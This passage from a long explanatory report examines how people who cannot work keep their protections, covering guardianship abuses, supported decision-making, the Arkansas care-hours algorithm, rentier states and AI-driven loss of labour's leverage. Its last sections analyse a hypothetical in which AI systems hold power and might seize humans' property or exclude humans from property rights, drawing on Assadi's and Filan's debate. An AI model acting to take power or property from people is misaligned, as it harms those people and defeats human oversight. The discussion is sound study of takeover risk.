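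Nobody knows exactly how many Americans live under such orders. The National Council on Disability, a federal agency, cited an estimate of 1.3 million adults and $50 billion in property in *Beyond Guardianship* (2018).

A good guardian can notice a missing payment, argue with a care home and refuse a harmful operation, even for a man with no living relatives. A judge can give her the legal power to protect him but can't order her to care what happens to him. If she is a professional, she may look after dozens of people and take her fees out of their savings. The judge depends largely on her own reports to find out whether she is doing the job well, and the man she looks after, who is the person most likely to dispute those reports, has lost the right to hire a lawyer.

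Rachel Aviv's 2017 *New Yorker* article *How the Elderly Lose Their Rights* describes how badly guardianship failed Rudy and Rennie North, a retired couple in Nevada. In 2013 a professional guardian named April Parks came to their door with a court order they knew nothing about, because the hearing had taken place without them. She moved them to an assisted living home and sold their belongings. Their daughter, who visited often, found out only after they had gone. Parks did the same to many others, and in 2019 a judge sentenced her to at least 16 years in prison.

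The Norths had savings, votes and a devoted daughter, and they understood what was happening to them. The court order made most of that useless overnight. The law can take away people's leverage as well as provide it, most easily when officials expect those people to be confused. In 2017, Nevada responded by giving everyone who faces guardianship the right to a lawyer, whose job is to argue against it in court.

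Inspectors watch a whole institution rather than one person's affairs, so they can compare the records of many residents. They can also arrive without warning. But they visit for only a day or two, and staff can behave well for that long. In 2011 an undercover BBC reporter filmed staff at Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol, slapping, pinning down and taunting patients with learning disabilities. The hospital charged public bodies about £3,500 a week for each patient. A senior nurse had already complained to the managers and then to the national regulator, whose inspectors had the legal power to stop the abuse months before the broadcast but did not use it. The hospital closed only after the broadcast, and eleven members of staff were convicted of crimes.

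### Supported decisions

Many disabled people object to guardianship even when the guardian is honest. They argue that the law should help people make their own decisions rather than hand those decisions to someone else. Article 12 of the disability convention supports them. It recognises that disabled people have *legal capacity*, the power to hold and exercise rights, on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. States must provide any support disabled people need to exercise that capacity, with safeguards against pressure and conflicts of interest.

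In supported decision-making, a woman with an intellectual disability might choose her sister and a friend to help her think about renting a new flat. They explain the lease in simple words, visit the flat with her and talk about what she would miss if she moved. She then makes the decision and signs the lease herself. The landlord can't ignore her signature just because she had help, as he couldn't ignore the signature of a businessman who had consulted his lawyer.

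Jenny Hatch, an American with Down syndrome, helped to make supported decision-making known. She worked in a thrift shop in Virginia and wanted to live with its owners, who were her friends. Her mother and stepfather asked for guardianship, and during the case Hatch had to live in group homes and could not go to her job. In 2013, when she was 29, a judge let her live with her friends. He made them her guardians for one year only and told them to help her learn to make decisions with support. Texas legally recognized supported decision-making agreements in 2015, and many other states have followed. Peru and Colombia went further and largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults.

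The UN committee that monitors the convention said in its first general comment, in 2014, that states must replace guardianship altogether. When nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee says decisions should follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences, rather than her best interests. Canada had foreseen this reading and, when it ratified the convention, reserved the right to keep using substitute decision-makers in appropriate cases. In 2015 the psychologist Melvyn Freeman and colleagues warned that the committee's view could leave people untreated during severe mental illness, and that they could lose other rights as a result, including the right to freedom and sometimes to life.

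The change is valuable for people who can express preferences, because they keep some power of their own, including the right to dismiss a supporter who bullies them. A man with late dementia who no longer speaks gains much less. Someone has to interpret his grimace when the nurse brings his tablets, and that person in effect decides. Under the new standard, the interpreter is supposed to consider what he enjoyed and refused in the past, rather than what a sensible stranger would choose. But he can't tell anybody if the interpreter gets it wrong or always finds the most convenient interpretation. Supporters can take advantage of people as guardians do, with less court supervision, and there is little good evidence on how often this happens.

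### The Arkansas algorithm

Tammy Dobbs of Arkansas, who has cerebral palsy, needs help to get out of bed, wash and eat. For years, a nurse visited, asked about her needs and used their own judgement to set her state-funded home care at 56 hours a week. In 2016, a nurse used a computer questionnaire instead, and Dobbs got 32 hours a week, although her condition had not improved.

Arkansas had switched to an algorithm. It used about 60 of the answers from a questionnaire of more than 280 questions to sort people into a couple of dozen categories, and everyone in a category got the same number of hours of care. A small change in one answer could move someone into another category and reduce their care by several hours a day. State officials said the method was fairer than leaving decisions to individual nurses, who might favour some clients. Avoiding favouritism is a reasonable aim, and some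 people did get more hours. But when clients asked why their hours had fallen, nurses could only tell them that the computer had decided.

Dobbs had plenty of comprehension in this report's sense. She knew exactly what she had lost, and she objected at once. But she was given no reason that she could dispute. If a nurse says, "You can feed yourself," a client can show that she can't, but nobody can challenge a number this way.

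Dobbs and others turned to Legal Aid of Arkansas, an organisation that represents people who can't afford lawyers. One of its lawyers, Kevin De Liban, worked out which answers affected the result and how by demanding documents, comparing clients and questioning officials under oath. Several of the officials could not explain the method either. The lawyers learned that the company installing the software had used a version that left out diabetes, and that a coding error was giving people with cerebral palsy too few hours. The state's staff had not noticed. Colin Lecher described these discoveries in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, in *The Verge* in 2018.

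In 2016 a federal judge ordered Arkansas to properly explain the cuts to the people who had sued. In 2018 a state judge stopped the state from using the algorithm because officials had not properly told the public about the change beforehand. He also blocked the department's attempt to bring it back through an emergency rule. Both judges helped the people affected by enforcing rules about notice and reasons, without having to decide how many hours Dobbs should get.

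Idaho had gone through a similar dispute. When the state cut its budgets for people with developmental disabilities, officials at first refused to reveal the formula it had used because they considered it a trade secret. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union obtained the formula and found that the data behind it were badly flawed.

In both states, people with little political power won against officials who had more, without any change in elections or public opinion. They found lawyers, who brought their cases before judges with the power to give orders. The law seems to have helped them even though their leverage had not otherwise changed, but the lawyers were themselves a source of leverage that the law had helped to create. Legal Aid of Arkansas gets part of its money from the federal government through the Legal Services Corporation. In 1996 Congress barred groups that take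 this money from bringing class actions, the kind of lawsuit that had opened Pennsylvania's schools to every excluded child. In 2017 the White House proposed abolishing the corporation, but Congress kept it.

### Stored leverage

People who have power now can use the law to bind officials later, on behalf of future children. Many of the parents who campaigned for disabled children's schooling in the early 1970s have died, but a disabled child who starts school this year still benefits from the act that Congress passed in 1975, even if the child's own parents have never written to a politician.

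How long a legal protection lasts depends partly on how hard it is to undo. Congress could repeal the 1975 act with a simple majority and the president's signature. Latvia's parliament would need a two-thirds majority to remove the article on social security from the constitution. The court had also relied on Article 1, which declares Latvia a democratic republic and which parliament can change only with a referendum. These obstacles give people who want to defend a right more time to do so. If nobody defends it, a government can appoint new judges, refuse to pay, or carry on as before.

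Germany in the 1930s gives a rough idea of how long a legal protection can last once its backer is gone. In April 1933 the new Nazi government dismissed most Jewish civil servants. Paul von Hindenburg, the president and a former field marshal whom Hitler could not yet risk offending, asked it to spare those who had fought at the front. The law exempted them, along with some others. Hindenburg died in August 1934, and about sixteen months later the government ended the exemption and dismissed the veterans too.

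Those months were worth having, and officials may have kept paying the veterans out of habit or because they thought a written promise ought to count. The 1975 act has lasted much longer, but every year it gains new supporters among parents of disabled children, who have a reason to read it and can vote. Nobody has been able to observe how long it would last if these parents could not vote.

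## If human work is no longer needed but people still govern

Many of the parents who can defend the 1975 act also work and pay taxes. If AI took over the work but people kept the vote and control of the law, the police and the army, governments would have to decide whether to go on supporting a whole population whose work they no longer needed.

This scenario is a conjecture. In late 2026 most adults of working age in rich countries still have jobs. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. That is bad for those young people, but the economy is still far from being able to do without workers.

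### Why states have needed their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their citizens largely because they depended on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. A government that wanted more revenue needed productive workers, so it had a reason to build schools. One that wanted a motivated army had a reason to give political rights to the men who might serve in it. Even a dictator needed clerks and policemen, any of whom might refuse an order.

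A formula shows how much tax revenue is at stake. *Position*, the 2026 paper on token taxes, takes it from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. The largest share of GDP that a government can raise by taxing work is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

where *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. American workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, so *α* is about 0.4. If we set *ε* at 0.5 for illustration, the government can raise at most 46 percent of GDP from work. If AI reduced the workers' share to 10 percent, the limit would fall to 9.5 percent, and if they received only 1 percent, to about 1 percent.

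The government could tax AI instead. The paper on token taxes proposes a surcharge on each use of an AI model, which only final customers would pay. This might raise a lot of money, but it would not make the government need those customers again. If the government pays a woman $30,000 a year and gets 10 percent of it back when she spends it, she still costs the government $27,000, so a government that cared only about its budget would do better to stop paying her.

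Soldiers have restrained governments in two ways. A government that recruits its army from its people can't treat them too badly, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated weapons and surveillance to weaken both restraints.

The Reds and Blues could stop a ruler by resisting together. But if his soldiers are machines that can defeat both groups at once, resistance achieves nothing, so neither group resists. A court can still announce that the ruler has crossed the line, but that no longer gives anybody a reason to act. "People still govern" could describe this country too, since the ruler is a person. So it matters a great deal whether one man controls the machines or a government that voters can replace.

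The history of conscription gives this argument some support. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after drafting men for the Vietnam War who were too young to vote. It ended the draft two years later but did not raise the voting age again. Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963, and it lowered its voting age in 1969. Young people's political rights have now outlasted mass conscription by half a century. Both governments still needed young people's work and taxes, though, so we can't tell what would have happened if they had stopped needing those too.

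### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) make the argument more bluntly in *The Intelligence Curse*. They say that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason. The name comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

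They expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. Somebody has to get oil out of the ground, and the oil will eventually run out, so even a greedy ruler has some reason to train his people for other work. Neither is true of an AI economy with good robots. They also reject the reply that some jobs are safe because we will always want a human to do them. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher for their children, but somebody still has to fund the school.

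They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. By their figures, oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They would worry if the revenue of ordinary rich countries began to look like that of these two. But Norwegians live about as well as anyone in the world, so a government's sources of revenue indicate how tempted it might be to neglect people, not whether it does.

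Drago and Laine say that powerful actors don't care about people out of the goodness of their hearts. The Dissenters who used their votes against slavery show that this is too strong. Drago and Laine have a better argument about the long run, though they admit that cultures and institutions are slow to change. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that societies changed their values when they took up farming and again when they industrialised, as different arrangements became more advantageous. Industrial states gained from having educated citizens with some freedom. If AI makes a different kind of state more successful, values might change again, though perhaps over generations.

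Their second reason for looking after people holds as long as elections are real. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to an earlier essay that became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, says governments would be fairly likely to step in. Voters may put up with large fortunes while they think capitalists make the economy grow, but they may be less patient with rich people who do no work and whose money grows without them. If all voters lived on public payments, they would also be at least as single-minded about those payments as retirees are about pensions.

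The payments could weaken the voters, however. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state depends on the citizens it taxes, while citizens who live on the state's money depend on the state. A government that can stop a critic's only income has leverage that few democratic governments have had over most of their voters. Whether it could use that leverage would depend on laws and courts like those that protected Latvian pensioners.

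### From a minority to everyone

The safety of today's dependants doesn't show that everyone could safely live as they do, because dependants now live among people who work. Nearly half of all Americans have a job.

Suppose that a village baker gives bread to his elderly mother. If everyone in the village depended on others for bread as she does, nobody would bake. With AI, machines would bake the bread, but the mother would no longer have a son who could stop baking in protest if somebody let her go hungry.

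A rough calculation shows how quickly this kind of protection might disappear. Suppose each dependent person has five close relatives, and whether one relative is needed doesn't depend on whether the others are.

| Share of adults who are needed | Dependants with at least one needed relative |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 25% | 76% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 1% | 5% |

When half of the needed adults are no longer needed, three quarters of the dependants still have a relative who could withhold needed work. Someone who saw how disabled children were doing at that point might conclude too early that their protection had nothing to do with anybody's work. Real families would fare less evenly, because relatives often live in the same town and do similar jobs, so some families would lose all their needed workers at once.

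Self-interested insurance would also stop working, because the Pension Game collapses once workers know they are the last generation with earnings to hand over. A person who owns a large share of an AI company has little reason to fear poverty in old age, so she doesn't need such a bargain.

On the other hand, some things might become easier for people who can't work. Today they are a minority whom others can resent as a burden. If hardly anyone worked, most voters would live on the same payments as people who can't work. Nobody could reasonably blame a healthy man of 30 for having no job, and blame matters a great deal when the public judges who deserves help. A woman with a profound intellectual disability would contribute as much to the economy as a former surgeon, which might raise her standing or lower the surgeon's.

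Which of these happened would depend partly on who owned the machines. If ownership were wide, many of the people who paid would also receive payments, so it would be hard to cut the payments without hurting the payers. If a few thousand people owned nearly everything, they might come to see everyone else the way many taxpayers now see people they think are lazy.

### What it would cost

The most hopeful reply is that supporting everyone would become very cheap. Paying each of the 340 million people in the United States $30,000 a year would cost $10.2 trillion. That is about a third of the country's current output of roughly $30 trillion, and nearly as much as federal, state and local governments together now spend. In a much larger economy, the same sum would be a small share of output.

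| Size of the US economy | Share needed to pay everyone $30,000 |
|---|---|
| $30 trillion | 34% |
| $60 trillion | 17% |
| $150 trillion | 6.8% |
| $300 trillion | 3.4% |
| $3,000 trillion | 0.34% |

An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 78 years to become ten times larger. At 10 percent it takes 24 years, and at 30 percent about nine. Much therefore depends on whether growth speeds up before or after people lose their jobs. A country that automated most work when its economy was only twice its present size would have to spend 17 percent of GDP, about twice the share that OECD governments now spend on public pensions.

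The table also assumes that $30,000 will still buy what it buys now. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI companies will outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a person spends a third of her $30,000 on housing, and housing costs rise tenfold along with the economy while other prices stay the same. She would then need $120,000 to live as before, and paying everyone that much would take 13.6 percent of a $300 trillion economy. The country could still afford it, but somebody would have to make sure the payment kept up with the cost of housing.

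Equal payments would not be enough for everyone. A man who needs two carers at all hours can't live on $30,000. If a million Americans each needed another $250,000 a year, the extra care would cost $250 billion, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the larger economy. Robots might reduce that cost, though some people would badly miss human company. But a government might replace many complicated entitlements with one simple payment and provide nothing more, which would endanger people who need this much care.

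Whether cheapness protects people depends on why anyone pays. Let *b* be what the people in power gain by supporting someone, *v* the amount they would give up because they think it right, and *c* the cost. They go on paying as long as

*b* + *v* > *c*

For a child who will become a taxpayer, *b* may be larger than *c* today, so even a government that doesn't care about her would pay for her schooling. If AI reduces *b* to zero, support depends on whether *v* is larger than *c*. A low cost then helps a lot, because people in power need to care only a little. But if they don't care at all, they will stop paying however small the cost is. If they dislike the people concerned, *v* is negative, and they might end support even if it were free.

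So if support is cheap, people have one less reason to end it, but they still need a reason to continue it. People often don't help even when it would cost them little. For decades rich countries have spent about 0.3 percent of their national income on aid to poorer ones, less than half the United Nations target of 0.7 percent, although more aid could have saved many lives. Voters care about foreigners, but apparently not enough to give up another 0.4 percent. Most people think their fellow citizens have a stronger claim to help, and those citizens can also vote.

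Competition between states could also raise the real cost of supporting people. Drago and Laine argue that a state which taxes AI to support its people may fall behind a rival that spends the money on more AI. How far it falls behind depends on what the rival's investment earns. Suppose one country pays its people 3.4 percent of output each year and its rival invests that share instead. If every dollar invested adds 10 cents a year to output, the first country grows about a third of a percentage point more slowly, and after 30 years its economy is about a tenth smaller than its rival's. If every dollar adds a whole dollar a year, the first country grows 3.4 percentage points more slowly and after 30 years has little more than a third of its rival's output.

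The second result overstates the danger, because in an economy growing that fast, $30,000 per person would soon be much less than 3.4 percent of output. The pressure would be greatest early on, while support was still expensive. A government that feared for its survival might then cut payments and promise to restore them later, when it could easily afford them but would no longer be forced to make them.

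Drago and Laine think abundance would protect people from a good deal of harm. But they argue that competition and greed have no natural limit, and that nobody should trust an arrangement in which they have no power.

### States that live on oil

No country has had an economy without workers, but some governments have been able to do without much of their people's work. A *rentier state* lives mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxes on its people's work. These states offer a rough test of both the idea that governments neglect people they don't need and the idea that governments support those people anyway once they can easily afford to.

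Political scientists have long argued over whether oil keeps countries from becoming democracies. A ruler with oil can keep taxes low and hand out jobs, so his subjects have fewer reasons to demand a say. Michael Ross, a leading defender of the view that it does, writes in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

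Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no such effect. They objected that earlier studies mostly compared different countries over fairly short periods. Countries that rely on oil may differ from others in lasting ways that also make democracy less likely, and researchers could mistake the effect of those differences for an effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, with some data going back to 1800. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and some results suggested they became less so.

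Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and the profits began to reach the rulers. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers and five times the rate of the larger producers.

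Haber and Menaldo had also looked at 53 countries that relied on resources and judged that 45 of them were helped or unharmed, since most had become more democratic. Andersen and Ross reply that this proves little without a comparison. Countries without oil had made much more progress towards democracy over the same years, so resource wealth may still have held the others back.

Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, partly because the timing fits the proposed mechanism. Oil seems to have become a political problem when the money went to governments. That is a problem for plans to support everyone by taxing AI, which would give governments the same kind of income. But the dispute is about whether dictatorships become democracies, whereas most people who worry about AI want to know whether democracies will last. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became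 less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already quite democratic did not.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Two dictatorships with similar oil wealth show how differently rulers can treat people they don't need. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, and between 1995 and 2014 both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle controlled the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

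Equatorial Guinea is strong evidence that we can't rely on a government to support people just because doing so is cheap. Basic health care in a poor country costs about $100 per person a year, little more than 1 percent of $8,000. That is a smaller share than the 3.4 percent in the American calculation. The government could easily have paid for this care, but it let children die instead.

Being able to afford schools and clinics was not enough to make Oman's rulers spend much on them. Oman had oil income from the mid-1960s, but Sultan Said's 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it educated the people. By then a rebellion had begun in the south, and the rebels soon aimed to overthrow the whole regime. In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Within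 days the new sultan ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year.

Qaboos told the British privately that the country's stability depended on rapid development. Eibl and Hertog then tested the idea on countries around the world. In oil-rich states that faced a serious movement to overthrow the central government, secondary school enrolment 15 years later was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich states without one. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist rebellions had no such effect, perhaps because a government can't easily buy off people who want to leave. These results suggest that rulers responded to the threat of being overthrown.

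Oman defeated the rebels by 1976 but kept its schools and clinics. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare systems tend to last because cutting them would give a new opposition something to rally around. Drago and Laine argue that such concessions are never secure, since a ruler can always return to repression, and that AI would let him spot nearly every threat early. Omanis kept their gains for decades after the rebellion, which counts against the claim that concessions are never secure. But they could have rebelled again throughout that time, so Oman's record doesn't show whether the gains would last under a ruler who could use AI to spot threats early.

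A small payment also might not keep the peace where people can still rebel. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, argue that sharing a large portion of oil income can prevent violence, while sharing a small portion can trigger it. Paying people directly worked best for preventing conflict. In an economy of $300 trillion, $30,000 a person might be plenty to live on and still be a small share of the wealth.

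*Position*, the token-tax paper, makes rentier states sound much worse than this, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. Average income can hide a great deal of poverty, but a country where most families lacked food and medicine could not have brought child mortality down to 9 per thousand. The claim is much closer to the truth for Venezuela, whose economy collapsed in the 2010s, and it would fit Equatorial Guinea well.

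### Citizens and foreigners in the Gulf

Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates already live somewhat as everyone might in an economy run by AI. They make up about a tenth of residents. Most pay no income tax, and the state gives them schooling, health care and often a job, while foreigners do most of the other work.

The country needs these foreigners as a group, since building sites and hospitals would soon close without them, but an employer can replace nearly any one of them. Like fruit pickers on temporary visas, they also have little leverage, because a worker who leads a strike risks deportation. They therefore have far less protection than the people whose work the country could do without.

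Citizens may be better protected because the ruling families want their loyalty, which would give citizens leverage, or because nearly everyone there believes the oil belongs to the citizens. Both are probably true, and in either case the benefits depend on who counts as a citizen. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. The government said these women could keep their social benefits, but they had lost the status that entitled them to those benefits.

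Governments in the Gulf have also reduced benefits when money was short. In 2020, after the oil price collapsed, Saudi Arabia stopped a monthly allowance for government employees and tripled its sales tax to 15 percent. Unlike British pensioners who lost the winter fuel payment, Saudis had no election in which to object. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) describes experiments in which Qataris chose between subsidies and kinds of spending. They had clear priorities, but a survey doesn't oblige a government to act on them.

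### Norway and Alaska

Norway comes closest to the case in which people still govern. When Drago and Laine wrote, its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and Norway ranked second on the United Nations' Human Development Index. They quote the economist Steinar Holden, who has advised Norway's finance ministry and doubts that other countries can easily copy its example. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press, long before it found oil.

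Norwegians still work, though, and their taxes provide much of the state's revenue. The fund alone could not support them. Norwegian policy allows the state to spend roughly 3 percent of it a year, which would come to about $9,000 per person. To pay every American $30,000 a year at the same rate, the United States would need a fund of $340 trillion, more than eleven times its current annual output. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a huge outside income well, but it has never had to do so when its people's work was no longer needed.

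Alaska pays its residents directly. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put part of the oil income into a permanent fund, and in 1982 the state began to send everyone an equal yearly dividend. Babies qualify too, and their parents collect the money. Nobody has to be poor, disabled or looking for work, so almost every voter has a stake in the payment.

This did not make the dividend safe. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it in 2016. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year because the constitution protected the fund's capital but not the payments. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to pay the full amount. Legislators mostly refused, since this would have required cutting schools and other services, imposing new taxes, or overspending the fund.

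Alaskans kept their votes throughout, and the people who cut the dividend had to answer to them. Voters wanted the dividend, school funding and no income tax, but they could not have all three. In 2025 each resident received $1,000, the same as in 1982, when that sum bought about three times as much.

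## If AI systems hold the power

Alaskans who lost half their dividend could at least vote against the governor who vetoed it. But if AI systems did all the work and also ran the police, courts and armies, people could no longer force anyone to do anything. They would then be safe only if AI systems gained something by leaving them alone or cared what happened to them.

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson compared living among robots far more capable than people to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she looks for pleasant company, low prices and safety from robbery, but she doesn't need the locals to share her values. Hanson argued that people should want much the same from robots. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with a law that also protected people's property, people could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich economy.

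Hanson's retiree has some advantages that people ruled by AI would lack. If Portugal treats her badly, she can go home, and her own government can complain on her behalf. The Portuguese also gain from her pension, which comes from abroad. People ruled by AI would have nowhere else to go, and they could spend only what the AI systems had let them keep. Hanson's comparison therefore needs a reason why the AI systems would keep applying their law to people once they could write a new one.

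### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi offers a selfish reason in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI laboratories, so he has a financial interest in AI development continuing. That is a good reason to check his argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

In an essay last revised in January 2026, Assadi proposes that people give property rights to future AI systems that have lasting goals. These systems could earn wages, own shares and refuse work. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have made a similar proposal, but they assume that AI systems would want to hire people. Assadi thinks people could be safe even if they did no work and lived entirely on what they owned.

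He explained why to Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety research. The argument goes like this:

1. AI systems of three grades do all the work and own property. Grade A is the weakest and grade C the best.
2. People do no useful work, but they still own land and shares.
3. The AI systems consider taking everything people own, on the ground that people are useless.
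4. Grade A can see that better systems will one day make it useless too, though it will still have its savings.
5. If the AI systems have already robbed people for being useless, the others will have a precedent for robbing grade A.
6. Grade A therefore opposes the robbery. So does grade B, and so does grade C if it expects a grade D.

Suppose, for illustration, that people own 10 percent of all property and each of the three grades of AI owns 30 percent. If the grades took people's property and split it equally, grade A would gain about 3.3 percent of all property and then have 33.3 percent to lose. It should oppose the robbery if robbing people raises its own risk of losing everything by more than 10 percentage points. If people owned only 1 percent, a rise of more than 1 point would be enough, because grade A would gain so little. Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most of the world's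 property, so the temptation to rob people should shrink over time.

But this argument works only if robbing people raises grade A's own risk of being robbed, which requires AI systems to treat what happened to people as a precedent. If grade C would rob grade A as soon as grade A became useless, whatever had happened to people, grade A gains no protection by sparing them.

Assadi thinks they would, because everyone who owns something benefits when property is secure. He asks why the other 49 states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. They could change the constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a war. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the states hold back mainly because a seizure would make everybody else worry about their own property and stop investing.

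He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent, the harvest fell by 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60 percent of their people. The civil war did some of this damage, but peasants who expect soldiers to take their grain also have a reason to plant less.

Filan's main objection is that people in an AI economy, unlike that peasant, would produce nothing. Property rights are useful because they encourage people to work and invest, but someone who produces nothing can't produce less after being robbed. Output would fall only if the AI systems doing the work took the robbery as a warning, and Assadi's historical evidence can't show that they would.

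### Where AI systems might draw the line

Filan suggests that AI systems could draw a line between those who do something useful and those who do nothing, with grade A on the safe side. Assadi replies that grade A won't stay on that side, and that a rule against feeding those who don't work is bad for anyone who plans to stop working.

If technology eventually reached its limits, the best AI systems might never have to stop working. Grade C would then have no successor to fear, and the argument could fail for it and then for each earlier grade in turn, as the Pension Game does once workers know which generation is the last. Assadi thinks such limits are far away. He adds that fashions and business methods would keep changing even if engineering stopped advancing, so a system that was perfect for one economy might be useless in the next.

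Assadi has another answer that doesn't require grade C to fear anything. Filan imagines that the best systems do 60 percent of the work and weaker ones do 40 percent. If the best systems robbed people, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay, and the property might not be worth the trouble. Filan objects that the best systems could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, whereas an American army that conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of its own soldiers. Assadi replies that the weaker systems could wreck their computers first. Simple jobs may also always suit small, cheap models, in which case the victors would have to build replacements.

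AI systems could also deny property rights to humans alone. No AI system would have reason to fear that rule, because none would ever become human. Societies have often excluded whole groups from property rights in this way. Under the English and American doctrine of *coverture*, a wife's money and belongings generally became her husband's when she married. Husbands kept investing because they knew the rule applied only to wives. In the American South, slave owners' property rights, including their legal ownership of enslaved people, were secure for generations.

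Assadi could answer that these groups had never had equal rights, and that taking property from existing owners is more alarming. But the Nazi government took businesses, homes and savings from German Jews during the 1930s, and most other Germans went on working and investing as before. Assadi borrows Martin Niemöller's lines about people who failed to speak out when the regime came for others. He notes that Niemöller at first supported Hitler, and became a dissident only when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. Niemöller learned late that persecution spreads, and millions of others never acted on that lesson.

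AI systems might foresee such things better than Germans did in the 1930s. They might also correctly foresee that a rule against humans would stop at humans. Assadi doubts that they would draw the line between humans and AI systems, since most possible divisions never lead to a war. He expects many firms and other groups to include both, which would give them common interests. He thinks AI systems would be most tempted to draw this line if people had kept them without rights, because they would then all share a grievance.

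Filan also worries that a single robbery might start others. If each powerful AI system has a 0.5 percent chance of deciding to rob people, and the systems act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 39 percent with 100 systems and 92 percent with 500. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but he thinks the other systems might police the offender to protect their own property.

### What the argument needs

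Assadi is fairly open about the conditions. There must be many AI systems at different levels of ability, and they must gain power gradually, while still using human property law. They can coordinate better than people do, but not so well that they act as one, and they must not hate people.

If one system could quickly do everything by itself, it would not need an economy and would have nobody to fear. Assadi puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. He also told AXRP that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction would be roughly 5 to 10 percent if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they did not. These are personal guesses, but he is more optimistic than many of his critics.

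Assadi uses colonial history to argue that the strong rarely take everything. The British left many Indian princes their lands, and the Mongols decided to tax northern China instead of turning it into pasture. His clearest exception is Tasmania, where British settlers killed most of the Aboriginal population in the early nineteenth century and the government moved the survivors to a settlement on a small island. Their descendants still live in Tasmania. Assadi attributes what happened there to the enormous gap in technology and the lack of any shared legal system. This is a problem for his argument because the gap between people and AI systems might become even larger, and whether people kept their rights would then depend entirely on the shared legal system.

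The Cherokee had something closer to a shared legal system. They adopted American farming methods, set up a government modelled on that of the United States and made treaties with it. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and in the 1830s the federal government forced them to move west. Thousands died. Assadi considers this irrational, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises, which led to costly wars. He may be right, but the prospect of those costs did not protect the Cherokee. President Jefferson's earlier policy, which Assadi calls economically rational though not necessarily just, would have left them perhaps a tenth of their land.

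Even if AI systems respected everyone's property, that would protect only people who own some. People with profound intellectual disabilities usually own very little. They depend on tax-funded benefits and services, and the US Supreme Court ruled that Ephram Nestor's pension was not his property. AI systems could therefore respect all property rights and still let people with these disabilities starve. They would have to rely on human owners to support them, or on AI systems to keep collecting taxes for them.

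### Why the young don't rob the old

Retirees own a great deal, most of them no longer work, and younger people could outnumber and overpower them, yet hardly anyone proposes taking their homes. This precedent seems to support Assadi's argument, but he told AXRP that he didn't want to rely too much on the comparison, because people have special norms about the old.

In an online discussion about AI and property, one sceptic listed three reasons why young people don't kill the old and share out their belongings. Young people hope to retire one day, they love their parents, and they would find it hard to organise against older people, who already have a lot of power. The sceptic thought that only the last reason might apply to AI systems, and that much smarter systems would soon overcome that difficulty.

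| Why the young leave the old alone | Whether it would apply to AI systems |
|---|---|
| They expect to grow old | Only if AI systems expect to become obsolete and will still want their savings |
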